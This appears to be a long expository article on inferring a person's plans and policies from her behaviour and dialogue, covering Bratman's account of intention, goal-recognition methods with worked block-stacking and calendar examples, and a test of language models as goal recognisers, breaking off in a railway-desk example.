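# Inferring a person's standing plans and policies from behavior and dialogue

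## Plans, policies and momentary endorsements, and what it takes to observe them

An AI assistant that acts on a person's behalf needs some idea of what that person wants. Its designers can base this on what she approves of in the moment, such as a suggestion she accepts or a draft she praises. They can also base it on the plans and general policies by which she runs her life, such as finishing a degree by spring or keeping Sundays free. Plans and policies are states of mind, so the assistant has to infer them from what she does and says. It is an open question whether this is easier or harder than finding out what she approves of in the moment.

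Suppose an assistant manages a user's calendar. In one week, three colleagues invite her to 9 a.m. meetings, and she declines them all. The assistant might conclude that she takes no meetings before ten and start refusing them for her. But she may have a sick child at home this week, or no interest in those meetings. She may also decline morning invitations by reflex, without any rule in mind. Each explanation fits the three refusals, but they call for different responses to a morning invitation the following week.

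### Plans, policies, habits and endorsements

A plan is an intention to do something over time, usually a partial one that settles some later choices and leaves further steps to work out. This account comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who developed it partly with computer scientists. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think, and distinguishes the plans the agent has adopted from the recipes it merely knows. An observer needs the same distinction, because someone who reads three articles on marathon training knows a recipe but may have no plan to run.

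Adopted plans have gaps. In one of the paper's examples, a woman plans to give a lecture, attend a meeting and pick up a child from school, but has not decided what to do between the meeting and the pickup. She also plans to buy a book on the way, but has not decided which route to take or which credit card to use.

A policy is a general intention. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, also calls it a personal rule, and his example is a diner who resolves to have only one glass of wine so that she can work after dinner. A plan may concern a single trip or a single degree, whereas a policy concerns a kind of situation that keeps coming up. English marks the difference faintly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "I intend to walk home" can be about this evening, while "I intend that I walk home" only makes sense as a description of a general practice.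 (Machine-learning researchers use "policy" for any rule that maps states to actions, whether or not anyone intends it. "Action rule" is a safer name for that.)

Some policies affect a person's conduct by governing her reasoning. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes self-governing policies, which are about how much weight to give various considerations in deliberation. A mother who treats breakfast with her children as a strong reason, and a colleague's convenience as a weak one, has such a policy, and it may affect her choices about meetings, travel and where to live. Bratman defines valuing something, in the basic case, as having a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that moves one to act.

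A habit is behavior that a familiar cue triggers without a present intention. For example, a user may see an invitation for eight or nine o'clock and click "decline" before thinking about it. To an observer, this can look just like a policy.

A momentary endorsement is a person's approval of an option or an output at one time, which she may show by a rating, a click, an acceptance or a word of praise. Bratman has no such term, but his diner is close to an example. When the second glass is in front of her, she values two glasses over one, just this once, while still valuing a pattern of one-glass dinners over one of two-glass dinners. Bratman treats the passing valuation as an intention about her present reasoning only. If an assistant asked her at that moment whether to order the second glass, she would sincerely say yes, contrary to the rule she had set herself.

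Bratman grants that when a person's present ranking of her options conflicts with an earlier policy, the ranking normally overrides the policy, and he calls the refusal to admit this "policy worship". But he thinks she can reasonably keep to the policy if she knows that she would later regret giving in and would be glad to have held out. He also argues that the policy has the better claim to represent where she stands, because it organizes her thought and action over time, while the passing valuation structures only the present moment. On this view, an assistant cannot simply put policies above momentary endorsements. It would need to know both, as well as something about what she is likely to regret.

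### What people use plans for

People make some decisions in advance rather than leaving them all to the moment of action. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for this. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to do some of it beforehand. People also need to coordinate their own activities and to coordinate with one another.

His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he has decided to take it, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and his other plans narrow the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he has to take a taxi or a bus afterwards. His spouse makes plans to meet him when he arrives. In this kind of reasoning, a person's plans have to be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, and she has to fill them in with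 means by the time she needs them.

A plan would not work if the person reopened the decision every hour. Bratman therefore holds that people keep their intentions by default. They usually do not deliberate about whether to reconsider, but rely on habits of noticing problems or passing over them. He imagines someone on her way to a theater who learns that a string quartet is playing elsewhere that night. She might have chosen the quartet if she had stopped to reconsider. But reconsidering takes time and effort and can upset other arrangements, so it may be reasonable for her to carry on to the theater. Bratman and colleagues had already designed an artificial agent with a similar balance. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, and an override mechanism reopens a plan when an option meets certain conditions for a problem or an opportunity worth a second look.

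*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that reinforcement learning, a widely used computational approach to how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices, casts doubt on two of Bratman's claims. The first is that people end their deliberation by forming an intention, before they plan. The second is that they then switch from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. If people keep revising their ends as they see results, an observer will find no clear moment when a plan begins.

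### Four tests of observability

An observer sees only a person's clicks, words and movements, and has to infer both policies and approvals from them. Calling a state of mind observable means claiming that it can be inferred well from such evidence, and four tests help evaluate that claim.

- How often does evidence appear? A rule about morning meetings may come into play several times a month, a rule about lending money to relatives once in five years.
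- How many rival explanations fit the evidence? Three refusals fit a policy, a habit, a sick child and plain lack of interest.
- How long does the answer stay valid? "She likes this draft" may be out of date by the afternoon, while "she is studying for a law degree" should hold for years.
- How can anyone check the answer? A forecast about next week's invitations can turn out false in plain view. A claim about how much weight someone gives to her children's mornings is much harder to catch out.

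Computer scientists who model other agents treat the same issues as modelling assumptions. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) ask whether each method allows the observed agent to act with some randomness, as people do when they make mistakes, and whether it treats the agent's behavior as fixed or changing. Early methods assumed fixed behavior to avoid the work of tracking change. Albrecht and Stone also ask whether the observer knows which factors the agent's decisions depend on. An observer who neither knows these factors nor can reconstruct them from the record may make very unreliable predictions. The number of candidate plans also often grows exponentially when actions form complex hierarchies.

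### What three refusals show

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should shift belief among rival explanations. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses.

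Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that the user has a policy against early meetings, 0.2 that she has a temporary reason to avoid them, and 0.6 that she has neither and takes each invitation on its merits. She declines a 9 a.m. meeting with probability 0.95 if she has a policy or a temporary reason, and with probability 0.4 if she has neither. If refusals are independent given the hypothesis, the likelihood of three in a row is 0.95³, or about 0.857, under either of the first two hypotheses and 0.4³, or 0.064, under the third. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.171, 0.171 and 0.038. Dividing each by their sum gives the posterior probabilities in the row for three refusals below.

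| Refusals so far | Policy | Temporary reason | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Repeated refusals make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not help distinguish the policy from the temporary reason. After n refusals, the odds between those two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by (0.95/0.95)ⁿ, which is 1 for every n, so seven more refusals leave the odds unchanged. Refusals also cannot distinguish a policy from a habit that leads to just as many of them. If half of the policy's prior probability of 0.2 belonged to such a habit, policy and habit would each end up with a probability of about 0.22.

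Evidence from different conditions is more informative. Suppose a fourth invitation arrives a month later, when any temporary reason has an even chance of having lapsed. If it has lapsed, she would decline with probability 0.4. The likelihood of a refusal under the temporary-reason hypothesis is now 0.675. A fourth refusal raises the probability of a policy to 0.55 and lowers that of a temporary reason to 0.39. An acceptance would lower the probability of a policy to about 0.10. The assistant can therefore learn something by waiting, though slowly, and it has to handle the invitations in the meantime.

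A sentence from the user can distinguish a policy from a temporary reason faster. Suppose that after the three refusals she writes, "I don't do meetings before ten," and that the chance of her writing this is 0.3 if she has the policy and 0.01 otherwise. The probability of a policy then rises from 0.45 to 0.96. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the likelihoods. Her sentence is thirty times as probable under a policy as under a temporary reason, whereas each refusal that week was equally probable under both. "Sorry, awful week" would be equally strong evidence for a temporary reason.

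In keyhole recognition, an observer infers the plan of someone who is not trying to convey it, as when the assistant has only the refusals as evidence. In intended recognition, the person acts or speaks so that the observer will recognize the plan, as when the user tells the assistant her rule.

### Whether policies are easier to observe than endorsements

Much in Bratman's account suggests that policies are easier to infer than momentary endorsements. A user's approval of one draft is a single event, whereas every early invitation is another chance to observe the same rule, so evidence accumulates. Because people keep their intentions by default, evidence from March is still relevant in June. Even a visible change of course may leave the larger plan intact. Bratman mentions a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law while pursuing the same degree; an observer who had inferred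 only that she was getting a law degree would still be right.

People also have practical reasons to tell others about their plans and policies. A traveler's spouse needs to know the arrival time, and colleagues scheduling a meeting need to know about a rule against mornings. So people mention plans and policies in calendars, messages and conversation even when they don't have an assistant in mind. Plans also lead to steps that others can observe. Someone who intends to fly on Sunday buys a ticket and books a taxi, whereas a passing approval may not lead to any such steps. And because a person's plans have to fit together, an observer who knows one of them can rule out some guesses about the others.

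By contrast, a policy shows only when its condition arises. If nobody invites the user to a meeting before ten, her rule about such meetings leaves no trace in the calendar, however firmly she holds it. An approval is easier to observe, because asking "Is this draft all right?" gets an answer within seconds, and she is well placed to know what she approves of now. But she may be answering out of politeness, and her approval may not last the day.

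Exceptions also make policies harder to infer. The diner who gives in to a second glass on her birthday may still have her one-glass rule, and people often fail to act on their intentions. The numbers above assumed that a user with the policy makes an exception one time in twenty. If she makes exceptions three times in ten, the probability of the policy after the same three refusals is about 0.25, compared with 0.62 for the temporary reason. An observer who does not know how strictly someone keeps her rules cannot tell how much evidence a refusal or an acceptance provides.

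Some of what people call their plans may be too loose to find. In his review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram says that mobile phones have accustomed people to rearranging things almost minute by minute, and that such arrangements are hardly plans in Bratman's sense. He considers the reply that these people are just filling in a loose plan, and answers that it doesn't look that way to the lunch date they are standing up. He makes the point in passing and offers no data, but if he is right, the stability that made evidence from March good for June is weaker than the theory suggests. Where a plan is loose, an observer may be looking for something that does not exist yet. The woman on her way to the bookshop has not decided which card to use. If an assistant asks her, she will answer, but she may make up the answer on the spot.

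Asking can also disturb a settled plan. The theatergoer keeps to her plan for the evening because she does not reconsider it. Asking her "There is a quartet tonight, would you prefer that?" makes her reconsider. If she says yes, the assistant has learned what she endorses on reflection at that moment, but she no longer has the plan it set out to discover.

Self-governing policies are probably the hardest to observe. Two users might both decline every 9 a.m. meeting during term, one because she gives great weight to taking her children to school, the other because she gives great weight to sleep. Their calendars would be identical, and only an unusual occasion, such as a morning meeting in the school holidays, would tell them apart. Even then, other weightings would fit what they did. The assistant also can't learn the weights by asking each user what she thinks is best. The Notre Dame Philosophical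 Reviews review of Bratman's earlier essays, *Structures of Agency*, describes a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children exceeds that of her own child, but who still values her own child's welfare more. On Bratman's view, this valuing is a policy of giving the child extra weight in deliberation. The reviewer doubts that the view can explain why such a policy is rational. Even if it can't, asking the parent which outcome is better would reveal her belief but not her policy.

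A person could report her policy directly if she knew it. But people can misconstrue their own intentions, and Millgram relates that Bratman uses this point against philosophers who try to reduce the demands on intention to demands on belief. A stated rule is therefore strong evidence, but what the person goes on to do can still correct it. Policies differ in how often they come into play, how many exceptions the person makes and how much she says about them unprompted, and the definitions do not fix any of these.

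## Inferring a goal from actions in block-stacking problems

Computer scientists have long studied a simplified version of the observer's problem. In goal recognition, an observer sees some of an agent's actions and infers which of several candidate goals the agent is pursuing. In plan recognition, the observer also infers the steps the agent is using to pursue it. Many of the test problems involve stacking lettered blocks into words. People don't organize their lives around such goals, but the problems are small enough to work through by hand and show clearly what the observer has to know beforehand.

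Suppose a woman has four blocks, lettered A, C, R and T. C sits on top of A, while A, R and T stand on the table. She can move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it, to the table or onto another uncovered block. She is building a stack that spells CAR, TAR or CAT from top to bottom, with the last letter on the table and nothing above the first. The observer sees her put C on the table and then A on R.

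A goal recognition problem consists of a domain (the possible moves and their effects), an initial state, a list of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The actions are in the right order, but some may be missing. The observer's answer can be a single goal, a set of goals that fit equally well, or a probability for each candidate goal.

### Plan libraries and planners

Early systems matched the actions they observed to entries in a plan library, a handwritten collection of ways to achieve each goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) cites Kautz and Allen (1986) as an example. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) describes a library as breaking each task into alternative methods and each method into smaller tasks, down to single actions. An entry for TAR might be "clear A, put A on R, put T on A",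 with "put C on the table" as the only method for clearing A.

If the woman temporarily puts C on T, nothing in this library matches her move, although it is legal and she can still finish the word. Ramírez and Geffner wrote libraries for four tactics in simulated robot soccer, including a frontal attack. None of these libraries accounted for a player who ran forward, turned toward another player and kicked. But a library can record how people actually do something, including customs that no efficient planner would produce.

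In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. Their method keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in order. In their example, someone rearranges six blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 actions from the initial state, but after three observed actions only "tray" can still be spelled in a total of 14, so the method excludes the other two.

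In the four-block problem, each word takes at least three moves. After the woman has put C on the table and A on R, she can still finish CAR or TAR in three moves total. CAT would now take four, because she would have to move A again, from R to T, so the method drops CAT and keeps the other two. With about 20 candidate words, Ramírez and Geffner found that an average of 10.3 remained when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and 1.24 when it saw them all.

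This filter excludes a goal if the person wastes any moves in reaching it, and people often waste moves. Suppose the woman first puts R on T, then changes her mind and puts R back. Every word now takes five moves instead of three, so the filter excludes all three candidates.

### Turning extra moves into probabilities

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with probabilities. For each goal G and observed sequence O, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in order, c(G, O), and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not, c(G, not O). The difference between them is

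Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).

A negative Δ means that the person would have had to go out of her way to avoid the observed actions if she were pursuing G. A positive Δ means that she went out of her way to perform them. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of complying with O, given G, is proportional to exp(−β c(G, O)), and that the probability of not complying is proportional to exp(−β c(G, not O)). Since these two probabilities add up to 1,

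P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

The positive number β determines how strongly the person favors lower-cost plans. With β = 1 and equal prior probabilities for the three words, the two moves give the following results.

| Word | Cheapest plan with both moves | Cheapest plan without them | Δ | P(O given word) | Probability of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| TAR | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
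| CAT | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

If she were building CAR, she could just as well have put C on T while she moved A, so she was no more likely to put it on the table. If she were building TAR, putting C on T would have required an extra move, since she needs T for the top of the tower. Her choice of the table is therefore evidence for TAR, even though it is consistent with a shortest plan for each of the three words.

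Suppose she then puts T on A. The differences become −1 for TAR, 2 for CAR and 3 for CAT, because she would have to take the tower apart to build either of the other words. The probability of TAR rises to 0.81, or would be 0.98 with β = 2. An observer who expects people to be efficient draws stronger conclusions from the same moves, but may be wrong about someone who is inefficient.

The method also handles the fumble. After the woman puts R on T and then moves it back, each word has a Δ of 2, so all three keep a probability of one third. Her next moves can still make one word more probable than the others.

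To find the two costs, Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the domain that becomes true once the observed actions have occurred in order. They then run an ordinary planner twice for each goal, once requiring the plan to make this fact true and once requiring it to leave the fact false. Three candidate words require six runs, and 20 require 40.

The formula is approximate because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, not the total probability of all plans of each kind. If a goal has four plans tied for lowest cost and only one contains the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of about a quarter, but the method gives them a half. Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans of the two kinds are unique or differ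 in cost.

The accuracy of the inference depends on how well the planner estimates the cost of reaching each goal. In tests with 20 candidate words, the true word was always among the most likely when an optimal planner computed the costs. On average, six words tied for most likely when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and 1.13 when it saw them all. But each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but with a tenth of the actions it never ranked the true word among the most likely. Even with all the actions, it missed the true word in about a quarter of the problems.

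In another of their domains, someone in a kitchen is preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner, and the observer sees only which objects she takes and which appliances she uses. With exact costs, the true meal was among the most likely in 88% of the problems when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and in all of them when it saw half or more. However, a computer generated the action sequences from a model of the kitchen, so the result shows only that the actions contain enough information to identify the meal if people cook as the model assumes.

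### Landmarks

A method that needs less computation counts landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. Every plan for TAR puts C on the table, A on R and T on A. Every plan for CAR puts A on R and C on A, but C can sit on the table or on T until then, so putting it on the table is not a landmark for CAR. Every plan for CAT puts A on T and C on A. A goal's score is the fraction of its landmarks that the observer has seen, and the method returns the goal or tied goals with the highest score.

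| Moves seen so far | Landmark score: CAR | TAR | CAT | Probability from costs: CAR | TAR | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| then A onto R | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| then T onto A | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Both methods pick TAR throughout. If she were building CAR and had happened to put C on the table, both would be wrong after two moves and right only once she put C on A. The landmark method loses some information because it doesn't penalize a goal for wasted moves. But a program can quickly find many landmarks in advance, and the observer then only has to count.

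### Language models as observers

An assistant built on a language model might recognize a goal without a planner or a list of landmarks, because the model has read a great deal about what people do and why. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested how well this works on standard planning problems from four domains: stacking blocks into towers, tracking a student's activities on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with dock robots. The number of candidate goals ranged from two in the campus problems to about 20 in the block-stacking problems.

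Each model received the rules of the domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. It had to score each goal, return the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its answer. An answer counted as correct if the returned set included the true goal. This criterion is lenient because a model that returned every candidate would always be correct, so the size of the set also matters.

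| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with 100% | Goals returned with 10% | Goals returned with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, returned nearly four times as many goals as the landmark method when evidence was scarce, so its wide apparent lead there is misleading. Gusmão and colleagues also calculated precision, which gives a correct answer less credit the more goals it contains. With a tenth of the actions, precision was 39.4% for landmarks and 27.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. With all the actions, GPT-OSS-20B scored higher, at 94.2% against 89.1%.

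GPT-4o did no better when it saw the complete plan than when it saw a tenth of it, and it did worse in between, falling to 31.9% when it saw 30% of the actions. Its explanations often contradicted its scores. For example, it would name a block as important and then favor a word in which that block did not matter. An assistant that worked this way would guess a user's plan from what people usually do, and watching the user for longer would not improve the guess.

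GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model when Gusmão and colleagues ran their experiments, did use further evidence but had trouble with long plans. Given all the dock robots' actions, about 52 per problem, it was correct 53.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the landmark method. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no answer.

The test may understate what language models can do. The prompt required the scores before the explanation, so a model could not use the explanation to work out its answer. The prompt also did not mention that actions might be missing, and some models mistook a gap for an impossible sequence. GPT-OSS-20B generated roughly six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, which may partly explain why it did better despite being smaller. Gusmão and colleagues did not test either model with the explanation before the scores.

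### People who look only a few moves ahead

So far, β has applied to whole plans. Many models of goal inference apply it to single actions instead. They assume Boltzmann rationality, meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use a version that comes down to

P(a | s, G) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′)).

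Here Q(s, a) is the estimated length of the shortest path to goal G that starts in situation s with action a, and the sum covers every action a′ available in s. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely and the observer learns nothing from them. As β grows, the probability that the person takes a best action approaches 1.

At the start of the four-block problem, the woman has seven possible moves. If she is building TAR, putting C on the table starts a plan of three moves, putting it on R or T starts a plan of four, and the other four moves each start a plan of five. With β = 1, she puts C on the table with probability 0.44. If she is building CAR or CAT, two of the seven moves start a plan of three, and the probability that she puts C on the table is 0.34. After this one move, the probability that she is building TAR is 0.39. Comparing whole plans gave 0.50, because the result depended only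 on whether she could have finished the word without ever putting C on the table.

Both versions treat inefficiency as noise, but people often make unnecessary moves because they did not think far enough ahead. Suppose the woman is building TAR and puts C on T, since T is free and she hasn't yet thought about the last step. She puts A on R, notices that T is covered, moves C to the table and finally puts T on A. After her third move, comparing whole plans makes CAR and TAR equally likely, because each word would take four moves with the observed actions and three without them. Yet if she had wanted CAR, she could have finished it by moving C from T straight onto A, which even someone thinking only one move ahead would have seen.

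*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans in this piecemeal way. Each time she plans, she considers a limited number of possible situations, and the model draws that limit at random. She then follows a partial plan toward the most promising situation she has found. When she finishes it, or something unexpected happens, she plans again from where she is. The paper links these partial plans to Bratman's account of intention, although here they are partial because her search is limited, not because she has deliberately left a decision for later.

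The observer uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It starts with several guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As each observation arrives, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. When a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, it can drop the unlikely ones and introduce new ones, including ones with goals it had discarded earlier. Unlike a standard method, the algorithm doesn't have to work out the best course of action for every goal in advance. In a block-stacking domain with five candidate words, its start-up computation took about 21 seconds, compared with 687 seconds for the standard method.

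The advantage is clearest when an agent fails to reach its goal. In one test domain, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realizing that it needs two other keys, so it can no longer get the gem. A method that compares the costs of successful plans must give the blue gem zero probability, because none of those plans contains these actions. Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers that the agent wants the blue gem when the agent opens the door, since an agent that had planned only a short way ahead would do that.

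Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with those of eight people who watched ten sequences in the maze, six of which involved inefficiency or failure. The algorithm's correlation with the average human judgment was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed Boltzmann-rational actions. The Boltzmann method went wrong when the agent turned back, because it treated undoing an earlier step as fairly likely noise rather than as a sign that the agent had a different goal.

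Similarity to human judgment does not establish accuracy, and eight people is a small sample. On generated sequences in the block-stacking domain, the algorithm ranked the true word first in 78% of cases after a quarter of the sequence and in 91% after three quarters. Many of these sequences came from the same model of planning that the algorithm assumed. In a separate test with sequences produced by five people, it ranked the true word first in 73% of cases after three quarters, compared with 87% for sequences from the matching model. In the maze, it did slightly better with people's sequences than with the matching model's. Limited planning therefore seems to describe reasonably well how people approach small puzzles. It does not cover systematic errors, such as repeatedly giving in to a temptation.

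### Goals that nobody listed

All these methods choose from a list of candidate goals. The four blocks also spell RAT, ARC and CART, and an observer who has only CAR, TAR and CAT on the list will divide all the probability among those three even if the woman is building CART. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) explicitly define the problem so that the true goal is always among the candidates, but nobody can draw up such a list for a person's life.

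The 2024 work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues relaxes the assumption. In their version of the block-stacking game, the target can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell, which gives between 145 and 807 possibilities per round. Their algorithm proposes ways to complete the partial words on the table, much like autocomplete on a phone, then checks each proposal against the moves so far. If a player stacks I on top of N and K, spelling "ink", the algorithm may propose "pink". If she then puts T on P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because she would have to take T off again to use P.

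Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the combined algorithm's guesses with those of 100 people, each of whom played eight of 16 rounds. The overlap between the two distributions of guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33 to 0.36 for the combined algorithm, 0.31 for exact inference over all possible words, and 0.30 to 0.32 for completing words without checking them against the moves. These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the parameters to resemble people. The algorithm also made some of the same errors as people. When the early moves suggested a misleading word, both tended to stick with it.

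The approach depends on knowing which partial results usually go together. In block-stacking problems, this knowledge comes from common English words. A person's goal may be harder to infer from her half-finished projects, especially when she is doing something unusual.

### Why a policy does not fit

Even with an open-ended list, the observer has to know which actions are possible, what they do and the cost of each. Ramírez and Geffner also assume that the effects of each action are certain and that both the person and the observer know the initial state completely. An assistant with access to a calendar can list the available actions, which are to accept, decline or propose another time. But it is not given the cost of an early meeting, which here means how much the user minds it, and this may be what the assistant has to infer.

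The methods also assume that a single candidate explains all the observed actions. A candidate can combine several goals, such as delivering two packages. Ramírez and Geffner's method can handle such candidates because a planner can look for one plan that achieves all the goals. But someone has to list each combination as a separate candidate, and ten goals that can be combined freely make 1,023 candidates.

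For policies, the most important feature of these goals is that they have an end point. The woman has achieved TAR when the tower stands, and nothing she does afterwards is relevant to that goal. Rosa and colleagues define a sequence of actions so that it stops once it reaches the goal. That makes sense for a trip or a degree, but a user who takes no meetings before ten keeps following her policy without ever reaching a state that completes it.

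The comparison of costs doesn't work without an end point. She can keep a rule against early meetings by doing nothing until an invitation arrives, so in a month without early invitations the plan's cost is zero. There may be no landmarks either. She has to decline an early invitation only if someone sends one, so the observer cannot say what fraction of the policy she has carried out.

### Rules written in temporal logic

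The nearest formal substitute for a policy is a goal written in temporal logic. The philosopher Arthur Prior founded this logic in the 1950s to study tense, and computer scientists later adopted it to specify how a system should behave over time. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The user's policy could be written as

always (early invitation → eventually decline).

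This means that whenever the record shows an invitation arriving for a time before ten, she declines it then or later. A rule for the builder might be "always not (C on T)". Such formulas describe a whole course of behavior, whereas an ordinary goal describes only the final state.

*Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti, Meneguzzi and De Giacomo, 2024) extends goal recognition to goals written as temporal formulas. The observer infers which formula on a given list an agent is pursuing, in domains where an action can have more than one outcome. The behavior still ends, so "always" means "until the end of this episode".

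Shah and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), learn the formula itself, which they build from templates for conditions that must always hold, events that must eventually happen and steps that must come in a certain order. Given demonstrations of how to set a table, their method recovered rules more than 90% similar to the true ones. But unlike a user answering her mail, demonstrators are trying to show the rule, and they perform the full task each time.

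A formula of this kind can also be true when she has no policy, or false when she has one. If no early invitation arrives, the record satisfies the formula automatically, and a habit of declining would satisfy it just as well as an intention to decline. If she accepts a single early meeting for a friend's sake, the formula is false, although she may still have her policy. An observer can allow for such exceptions by giving them some probability, as in the earlier calculation with the three refusals.

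Some towers are better evidence of a rule than others. Suppose the observer suspects that the woman has a rule against putting C on T, and watches her build several towers, each from the same starting position. TAR towers are of little use, because the most efficient way to build TAR already avoids putting C on T. CAR towers are more informative, because one of the two most efficient ways to build CAR puts C on T. If she has no rule and chooses between the two at random, she avoids putting C on T half the time, whereas with the rule she always avoids it. Each CAR tower in which she puts C on the table therefore doubles the odds that she has the rule. Five such towers would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.78.

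An observer trying to identify a person's policy therefore has to compare separate episodes, and learns most from those in which the policy rules out something the person would otherwise probably have done. The observer also has to recognize the person's short-term goal in each episode.

### Recognizing that someone has given up

People also drop their goals. If the woman puts C on the table and A on R and then goes to make coffee, the methods described so far leave the probability of TAR at 0.49 indefinitely, because they revise it only when they observe another action.

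In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment* (2003), Geib and Goldman treat the absence of expected actions as evidence that a person has given up a goal. Their method tracks the possible next steps for each goal she seems to have. If she still has a goal, some of her actions should contribute to it before long. The longer she does other things, the less likely it is that she still has the goal, and at some threshold the observer concludes that she has given it up. For example, if half of the steps open to her at any time would advance the goal and she chooses at random from all the open steps, the chance that eight actions in a row would contribute nothing to it is 1 in 256.

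When inferring a policy, the observer should count only the occasions on which it applies. Suppose the user has a policy of declining early meetings but accepts two in a row. If she makes exceptions one time in twenty, the probability of two in a row under the policy is 0.0025, so she has probably dropped it. If she makes exceptions three times in ten, the probability is 0.09, and the two acceptances could easily be exceptions.

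## Inferring a traveller's plan from a question at a railway desk

A passenger who asks a station clerk a question wants the clerk to understand her and chooses her words accordingly, unlike the woman stacking blocks, who did nothing to help her observer. In the late 1970s, computer scientists began to work out how a program in the clerk's position could infer a passenger's plan from what she says.

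In *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, Perrault, Allen and Cohen (1978) give an example set in Toronto. A passenger says "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" and the clerk answers "Gate 8," though the passenger hasn't mentioned a gate or even used a full sentence. They explain the answer by the plan that the clerk attributes to her.

### From the question to the gate

The clerk first identifies the speech act, which is what a person does by saying something, such as requesting, informing or warning. He takes the fragment as a request about a train to Windsor, with 3:15 as the time of either departure or arrival.

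Next he infers her goal. He expects people at the desk to want to board a departing train or meet an arriving one. Arriving trains end in Toronto, so a train to Windsor must be departing, and she probably wants to board it.

Her plan is then to be at the right place at the right time. She mentioned the time, so she knows it, but she probably doesn't know the place. Finding out the place is an obstacle, meaning a goal she can't easily achieve without help. The clerk removes it by telling her the gate.

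Obstacles also explain why a direct answer can be unhelpful. Someone who asks where the nearest service station is presumably wants to use it, so "Two blocks east" would mislead her if the station is closed.

A full question can take more steps. Allen and Perrault (1979), in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, show how a clerk gets from "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" to "Yes, at 3:15":

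1. Taken literally, the passenger wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who want to know whether something is true often want it to be true, so she may want him to know the time.
3. He has to know the time before he can tell anyone, so she may want him to tell her.
4. If he tells her, she will know the time, so she probably wants to know it.

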